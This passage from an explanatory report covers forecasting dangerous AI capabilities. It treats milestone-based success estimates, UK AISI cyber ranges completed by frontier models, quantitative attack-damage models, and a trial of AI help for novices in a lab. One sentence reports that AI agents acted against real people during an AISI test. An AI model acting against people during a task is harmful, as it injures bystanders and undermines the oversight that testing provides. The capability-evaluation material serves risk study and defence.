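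In a safety test, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. The method can also overestimate an agent's chance of success, because the agent may pass a milestone in a way that causes trouble later. *SkillHorizon* (2026) found that, among runs in which agents reached at least 80% of their intermediate goals, 92% delivered the complete result at the smallest workload but only 66% did at the largest. In one of its test environments, later stages sometimes rejected work that the agent had computed correctly because it did not meet their other requirements. Testers who start each stage from a tidy prepared state would miss such failures.

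### Whether a failure erases progress

The estimates so far are for a single attempt at the task. Someone who wants to misuse an agent can keep trying, and an agent acting on its own may be able to as well. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts, and found that this depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails.

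In the same four-step task, with a 10% chance of passing each step, the agent now gets 100 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass four steps in a row. A run of four successes can start at any of 97 attempts, with a 1 in 10,000 chance at each, so the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 0.97%. If the agent keeps every step it has passed, it needs only four successes anywhere in the 100 attempts. On average, 100 attempts would produce ten successes, and the agent's chance of completing the task is 99.2%.

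For $k$ steps, $B$ attempts and the same chance $p$ at each step, the formulas are

$$P_{\text{reset}} \le (B-k+1)\,p^k, \qquad P_{\text{kept}} = \sum_{j=k}^{B}\binom{B}{j}p^j(1-p)^{B-j}$$

On average, the agent in the example needs about 11,100 attempts to finish if failures reset the task, and 40 if it keeps its progress. Applying the same model to other step rates gives these chances:

| Chance at each step | One run without failures | 100 attempts, failures reset the task | 100 attempts, progress kept |
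|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 6.25 million | 0.002% | 14% |
| 5% | 1 in 160,000 | 0.06% | 74% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 20% | 1 in 625 | 12% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 1 in 16 | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then reanalysed the Gemini 1.0 record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an agent with that record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure resets the task, and 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The gap is large because forty failures cannot rule out a success rate of about 8.8% at every step. Over 100 attempts, that rate keeps the chance of completing the task below 1% if failures reset it, but makes completion almost certain if the agent keeps its progress.

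More testing helps much less when agents keep their progress. With 20 failures per milestone instead of ten, the limit rises to more than 2,400 attempts if failures reset the task, but only to 19 if they don't. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failed runs with resets and 16 million without. If users can save their work, developers who expect very heavy use of a model can't rely only on tests in which it never succeeded.

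Many tasks save progress at some points and not at others. Given enough attempts, an agent will almost certainly get through the short stretches between save points, so the longest stretch determines most of the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that testers should concentrate their runs on the milestones in that stretch.

Much computer work keeps its progress when a later step fails, because the files and finished code are still there. Developers also build agents to save progress. The system in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) saves the state of the software and the agent's context whenever the agent passes a milestone, and starts later attempts from there. However, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) points out that some targets change in response to failed attempts, for example by locking an account or recording more activity. Failing against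 such a target can make the next attempt harder, and neither column of the table accounts for this.

### Assumptions the tests do not check

The limits of 185 and 10 attempts require the agent's chances measured from prepared states to be at least as high as its chances in real use, whatever happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the tests do not check it.

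Some evidence suggests that an agent's own history affects its later performance. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models made new ones. Starting such a model from a clean prepared state would make it look better than it is. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, so it may matter less for current agents. A prepared state can also differ from a real one in how much time or money is left. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) gives these as cases where knowing the last milestone is not enough to predict the rest of the task.

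These differences would mostly make the estimates too high. The estimates could instead be too low if an agent reaches a state it understands better than the one the testers prepared, or if it learns from its failures. The model also assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone or take another route, and the results of Højmark and colleagues show how often that assumption can fail.

Success at different steps may also share a cause, such as instructions that happen to suit the agent. Multiplying the steps' separate success rates then gives too low an estimate for the whole task, as in the AGI forecast, and testers who start each step afresh would miss this link. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that agents' errors tend to cluster because an agent stays confused once it becomes confused.

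This could undo most of the method's advantage. If the milestones may be linked in any way, 40 failures spread over the four of them limit the agent's chance in a single run to about 9%, the same limit that 40 failures at the whole task would give. The lower limit of 1 in 2,700 depends on assumptions about how the milestones are related. Adding milestones makes the limit look even stronger. With ten failures at each of six milestones, the limit with resets rises from 185 attempts to more than 222,000, but that is justified only if every added milestone is necessary and the agent's chances there meet the same conditions.

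### From milestone rates to a date

None of these studies derives a date from milestone rates. A forecaster could try to by measuring the rates for a series of models, extrapolating each one, and calculating when the whole task becomes likely. Milestone rates are useful for this because they start to rise earlier than the success rate on the whole task. In the table, an agent whose chance at each step rises from 5% to 20% goes from 1 success in 160,000 runs of the whole task to 1 in 625. Testers who ran the whole task 100 times would probably see no successes at either point, but 100 runs at a single milestone would clearly show the improvement.

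The end of the process can be abrupt. Sinha and colleagues calculate the number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with probability $s$, if it has the same chance $p$ at each step and any error is fatal:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the tasks the model can complete half the time ten times longer.

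The forecaster also has to decide how many attempts to allow and whether a failure erases earlier progress. With four steps and 100 attempts at individual steps, an agent has a 50% chance of completing the task if its success rate at each step is about 4% when progress is kept, or about 32% when a failure sends it back to the start. If the step rate doubled every year, the agent would reach the second rate about three years after the first. If the agent had to complete all four steps in a single run without failures, it would need a rate of 84% at each step. The choice between these assumptions could easily affect the forecast more than better measurements would.

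Forecasters can't fit a trend to a record with no successes, like that of Gemini 1.0. If the assumptions hold, the record puts an upper limit on what the model can do now, but the next model might pass a given milestone, or it might take ten years before any model does. Forecasters can estimate dates only once agents sometimes pass some of the hard milestones.

Averages over milestones can mislead too. An agent that passes three steps 90% of the time and a fourth 1% of the time has an average of 68%, but it completes the task in only 0.7% of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the abilities an AI system needs for self-replication, which means copying itself across the internet. AISI's *RepliBench* contains 20 groups of tests for these abilities. AISI treats failure on them as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't claim that a model that passed them all could.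 According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get access to new computers and keep it. The trend in those two abilities is more useful than the rise in the average for forecasting when models will be able to replicate.

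AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use in a test changes both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A forecaster therefore needs to keep the limit the same across models, or measure how the results vary with it.

Extrapolating to more attempts is better tested than extrapolating to future models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely different requests were to produce harmful answers. They used the requests with the highest probabilities to predict the risk across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Their method applies to a fixed model, so it can help estimate what happens when millions of people use that model, but it can't predict when a better model will arrive.

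Testers could backtest milestone forecasts on tasks that agents now complete. They would measure how often older models that could not complete these tasks reached each milestone, then check whether those rates would have predicted when agents first completed the tasks. They could also count how often agents succeeded by a route that the milestones had left out.

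## Cyberattack skills and complete network intrusions

Hacking is the most fully measured dangerous AI capability, because testers have measured both the separate skills and something close to a complete attack, often using the same models for both. The UK's AISI made most of these measurements.

### Skills and simulations

AISI's isolated tasks are short, self-contained security problems in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. The suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks test skills such as cryptography, web security and working out how a program functions without its source code.

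AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole intrusion without human help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. An intrusion requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI counts the steps a model completes, so a failed run still gets a partial score. Unlike in the milestone method, the model works through the steps in one continuous run.

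### The trend on isolated tasks

AISI uses a model's success rates on the isolated tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. To measure task length, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

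In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the newer one. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reported that the newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. METR's measurements of software tasks gave a similar doubling time.

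Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy.

### Why the measure ran out

Testers can find a model's 80% horizon only if they have tasks long enough for the model to fail fairly often. AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

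For these results, AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. This limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it understates what they can do. When AISI removed it, GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth long task on every attempt, and success rates generally became too high to calculate a horizon. On the simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

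A trend fitted to capped results probably also understates the speed of progress. AISI found that recent models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so the gap between capped and uncapped ability is growing.

The top of the trend is also poorly supported, because it depends on the six longest tasks. AISI has few human timings for them, and six other tasks of the same length might have been much easier or harder for a model. Leaving out one model at a time does not test for this, because every model attempted the same six tasks.

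### Complete intrusions

By December 2026, models had completed three of AISI's ranges:

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in a later report |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | None |
| | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
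| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model that developers may continue training. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and the earlier one in 3 of 10, but this is too few runs to show that the later one was better at it, since both results could easily come from the same underlying success rate. But the later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before. A forecaster who records only the release dates of new models would miss improvements between checkpoints of the same model.

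The earlier checkpoint failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure gave little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The only other run, by GPT-6 Astra, ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

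*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, so the cap on the isolated tasks would have stopped it about 3% of the way through.

AISI built the tests and saw the results first, but it still expected progress to be slower than it was. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to last "a lot longer". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026.

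### How much warning the isolated skills gave

No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level isolated tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them on average and finished The Last Ones, a complete network intrusion. The first complete intrusion therefore came at most about a year after the first success on an expert-level task.

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, much earlier than extrapolating the time horizon would have suggested. The network takes a human 20 hours, which is 75 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, or 6.2 doublings. Starting from September 2025, models would have reached a 20-hour horizon in early 2028 at the faster doubling rate and in late 2029 at the slower one.

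This comparison tests the trend a little unfairly. AISI describes its curve as a summary of past results, not a prediction. Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its runs, not 80%, and had forty times as many tokens. Other models in 2025 may also have had longer horizons than Sonnet 4.5.

The network's 32 steps average about 38 minutes of human work each, so treating them as one 20-hour problem would be the bigger mistake. The simulation didn't penalize models for setting off alarms, so a model that failed a step could presumably try again without losing the access it had already gained. As the milestone calculations showed, an agent can finish a long task with a much lower success rate at each step if it keeps its progress after a failure.

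Partial scores on the range gave some warning that a model would eventually complete it, but didn't show when. The best model before Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22, including three runs in which it completed all 32. Its seven failed runs must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview often got stuck at about the same point as Opus 4.6, but when it got past that point, it sometimes completed all the remaining steps.

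That spring, the models that completed a full intrusion did at least have higher scores on isolated tasks. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, the model passed 71% of attempts at expert-level tasks, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview and 52% for GPT-5.4. Only the first two had completed The Last Ones. A forecaster could have used these scores to tell which model was closer to a complete intrusion, but could not have known beforehand that a score somewhere between 52% and 69% would be enough.

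By the summer, some isolated scores had stopped distinguishing between models that differed enormously on a whole network. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave two OpenAI models the same sets of isolated challenges. The first three rows below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the last from AISI:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack challenges | 94% | 100% |
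| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Complete runs of Zero Energy | None | 11 of 11 |

Part of the explanation may be that small improvements compound. If a model cannot recover from a failure, raising its success rate per step from 85% to 100% raises its chance of completing 20 steps in a row from 4% to 100%. AISI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the real difference between the models could be smaller than it appears in the last row.

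The list may also have lacked a component. AISI observed both Astra models doing original security research on Zero Energy. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. Challenges that each test a known skill might not reveal this ability. If it was missing from the list, the listed components were not sufficient, and a forecaster who saw GPT-5.6 Sol's high scores would have overestimated how well it would do on the whole network.

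Harder tests could still show differences between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved all 22 medium and hard isolated challenges at least once, but only 7 of 11 long scenarios and 19 of 197 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's most difficult suite. Irregular measured a sharp increase on FrontierCyber with GPT-6 Astra. Tests that the best model still mostly fails are more useful for warning than tests it has nearly mastered, even if both measure relevant skills.

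The integration gap is hard to date but was clearly short. Mythos Preview mastered AISI's longest isolated tasks and was also the first model to complete a simulated network, The Last Ones, so the tests showed no gap for that network. For Zero Energy, the gap was about six months, counting from AISI's report in May that it was running out of isolated tasks to its test of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The Webb telescope's gap, by comparison, was about 14 years. Nobody had to build a separate hacking system from finished parts, because the same models improved at both the individual skills and combining them.

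Both figures assume that models had already acquired the last necessary component. If an intrusion into a real company also requires reliably evading detection, Irregular's scores of about 50% suggest that models still lack this component and that the integration gap for such intrusions has not started.

The testing record also has a gap, because AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its security after AI agents acted against real people during one of its tests. It was able to resume most of its testing in the week of October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had concluded on September 1 that Astra met its Critical threshold, so independent testing was restricted when a government would have most wanted a second opinion.

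### What the simulations left out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the attacker started with access to the network. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to notice an intrusion and respond. Its results therefore don't show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access or cause damage while people were trying to stop it.

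A defender would add another step and could also undo the agent's progress by noticing the intrusion and removing the agent's access.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits of the test, taken from AISI's technical report. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that should have been closed to them at the start. In the next version, AISI plans to test models starting both outside and inside the network, so that it can measure breaking in separately from moving around inside.

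Other limits made the test harder than a real attack might be. The models had no internet access and no human to guide them, and the test network had no users or old, forgotten equipment, so it offered fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. But it tested them with their cyber safeguards turned off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

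The remaining disagreement is partly about what "hardened" means. One of the two ways a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results on Zero Energy to support OpenAI's rating. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if the two testers mean different levels of defence. A forecast of when attacks on hardened targets would arrive could therefore be correct by one tester's standard but too early by the other's.

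### Attacks in the real world

Harm did not immediately follow the test results. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK and three allies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). In late September software makers were issuing a record number of security updates, but nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

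Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The attackers mostly used widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC judged that these tools let them attack faster, more persistently, at larger scale and at lower cost, but gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

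The increase therefore came from easier attacks than those in AISI's hardest tests. Many organisations were still neglecting basic security, so attackers did not need a model that could do original research on a well-protected network. This resembles the Rumsfeld Commission's argument about missiles that only have to be good enough, except that here the easier attacks did arrive quickly.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

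Governments care more about damage than about captured flags or completed network intrusions, and two studies from 2025 tried to connect test scores to damage. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The time the fastest human team took to solve each task is a natural measure of its difficulty.

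The study considered a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large US company. It divided the scenario into six parts: the number of groups, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chances of success at three successive stages, and the damage from a successful attack. The study covered only the middle stage, in which the group develops malicious software and installs it on the company's systems. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated a 25% chance of success at that stage without AI.

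Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve. They first answered alone, then discussed their answers in one of two groups and gave a final estimate. The final estimates for the first four tasks were:

| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B |
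|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Overall, the experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. If nothing else in the scenario changed, expected damage would rise proportionally, by 20–40% for the models of the time and by 60–160% for the stronger model.

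The wide range reflects a disagreement about what the tasks measure. Members of Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves difficult problems would help them a lot. Members of Group B thought that competition problems are too tidy to reveal much about real attacks, which involve many connected difficulties. For the 244-minute task, the average estimate is 48%, but no expert gave an estimate close to that. More Cybench results would not settle the disagreement, and Murray and colleagues recommend directly measuring how much AI helps people at each stage.

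The sample was also small. Eleven experts accepted the invitation, but two could not attend and two left halfway through. After Murray and colleagues excluded two more for misunderstanding the question, the estimates for the harder tasks came from five people. Some participants felt pushed to raise their answer each time because the tasks came in increasing order of difficulty. Participants had about 15 minutes for each task and made different assumptions about whether the model could solve it once or reliably.

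Later events do not show which group was right, because nobody has measured criminals' success rates with and without AI. The NCSC's finding that the tools added no new capability fits Group B's caution. But the same report describes attackers working faster and at greater scale, which would increase the number of attempts, and the study kept that number fixed.

### Risk models with every step

In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the approach to every part of an attack. For each scenario, the yearly damage is

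$$R = N \times A \times \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts each makes in a year, $p_i$ the chance of succeeding at step $i$ after completing the earlier ones, and $D$ the damage from a successful attack.

Analysts choose representative combinations of attacker, target and method of attack. They estimate every factor twice, first assuming that attackers have no AI and then assuming that they use a model with given benchmark scores. Each estimate is a most likely value with a range around it. A simulation like Van Slyke's then combines the ranges into a distribution of yearly damage, which shows, for example, the chance that damage will exceed $1 billion.

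Modest changes can combine to cause a large increase in damage. Suppose, for example, that 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, that an attack has five steps which must all succeed, each with a 40% chance, and that a successful attack causes $2 million of damage. About ten attacks succeed each year, causing $20 million of damage. If AI raises each step's chance to 50% and doubles the number of attempts, about 62 attacks succeed and the damage rises to $125 million, about six times as much.

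As in the AGI forecast, the result also depends on whether the steps are linked. If one unknown, such as how well criminals use AI, affects the chance of success at every step, a simulation that draws each value independently will underestimate the expected damage.

These models make disagreements specific, and they can include changes in the number of attackers or attempts that a test of AI skills would miss. They can also show which step most limits attackers. Murray and colleagues describe a related way to find such bottlenecks. Their approach draws on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI, identifies any step that takes at least a tenth of an attack's resources, and measures how much AI reduces the resources needed for that step.

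The main weakness is the quality of the inputs. Few people know both AI and a particular kind of attack well, so Murray and colleagues also use language models as estimators after comparing their answers with those of human experts. This makes it easy to supply the many estimates a large model needs, but many language models learned from similar text and may make the same mistakes. The list of scenarios may also leave out an important attack route.

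A risk model of this kind takes the AI's test scores as given, so it doesn't predict when the risk will reach a given level. For that, a forecaster has to predict when models will reach each score, and AISI's experience shows how uncertain that is. The benchmark also has to remain difficult enough, because once models solve every task in it, the measured score and the estimated risk stop rising, even if the next model is much more capable.

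Checking the output against real damage is also difficult, because there is little data on harm attributable to AI. Murray and colleagues note that a numerical prediction can at least be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly figures barely change, some part of the model was wrong.

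## Biology test scores and success in the laboratory

An AI agent can carry out a network intrusion by itself, but making a biological weapon would still take a person doing laboratory work. A model's score on a biology test may therefore be a poor guide to what people can do with its help. AI matched top virologists on a hard test at least five years earlier than forecasters in 2025 expected, but it helped novices in a laboratory much less than the forecasters expected.

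### The virology test

The biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. In the version that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, 172 of the 279 questions require the model to interpret an image.

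Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists in their own fields, according to METR (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Two other recent Claude models scored 55% and 59%, so the test no longer clearly distinguishes between the three.

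Some months before o3's result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio later found that o3 could already match the best team.

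The respondents also estimated the yearly risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the top virology team. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports a median estimate of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That ability is much closer to an epidemic than a test score is, yet the experts linked it to a slightly lower risk. The difference may be noise, but the experts evidently took a high test score to mean that practical help would soon follow.

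They were more hopeful about safeguards. Their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed that AI companies made their models hard to misuse and that the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

An expert who believed the 1.5% figure should have raised their estimate to about that level once o3 met the condition. The Institute doesn't report whether any of the experts did. Later in 2025, after o3's result was public, it asked 77 forecasters and experts nearly the same question, and the median answer was again 0.3%. This second survey counted epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the figure higher if anything. The median may have stayed at 0.3% because the respondents differed from the first group, or because people revise their estimates less than they predict they will.

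### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a randomised trial that directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks on tasks that represent the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself.

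Participants were randomly assigned to two groups, which should have differed only in their access to AI. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters turned off. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no protocols and nobody to teach them. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

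The main measure in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people did so with AI and five without.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
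| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

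Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability of at least some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. They also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Both results favor the AI group, and a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

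Multiplying the success rates of the separate tasks would have misled a forecaster here, as it can with an AI agent's milestones. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed all three core tasks. If success at those two tasks were independent, the table implies that about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the other group would have completed both. In fact, 5% and 7% did, which suggests that the same few capable people tended to succeed at everything, although this is based on only nine people.

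### Who predicted the trial best

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 77 respondents to predict them. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts for the share of novices completing all three core tasks:

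| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The 12% forecast for people without AI was not clearly wrong, because at that true rate a group of 76 would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. But a true rate of 27% would have produced about 21 successes in the AI group, which had four. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% is hard to reconcile with that result.

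The virologists made the worst predictions of how many novices would succeed, perhaps because procedures that they do every week no longer look difficult to them. But their two medians imply that AI would multiply success by about 1.3, which is closer to the trial's combined estimate of 1.42 than the other groups' forecasts were. This suggests that the virologists' forecasts were useful for estimating the size of AI's effect, even though the superforecasters were better at predicting how many novices would succeed. Both conclusions are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

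The results changed views about epidemics only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Why AI helped so little

The results only partly fit the usual explanation, which is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits because a video can show people what to do with their hands. The results for the separate tasks fit less well. Researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because it depends so much on hands-on skill, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. The final results showed no sign that AI helped with assembling DNA, even though that task starts with planning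 that people can do entirely on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. They found that only 29 people in the AI group made their final attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original count had compared the 12 successes with the 56 people who had asked for the right materials, a rate of 21%, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of those 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

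Sixty people in the AI group asked for materials. If all of them had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been better than average at lab work. But it shows that bad advice could have lowered the AI group's success rate as much as poor lab technique did. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

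Rodriguez and colleagues work at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, another SecureBio article and the second that Mak helped to write. They argue that inexperience is a weak defence against misuse because the simplest route requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined experience, but the virologists' forecasts show that experienced scientists can misjudge beginners. In the trial, about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

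Many participants also made poor use of the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though most VCT questions depend on one. Training may not easily fix this, since everyone had already received four hours of it, and participants who used the models more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

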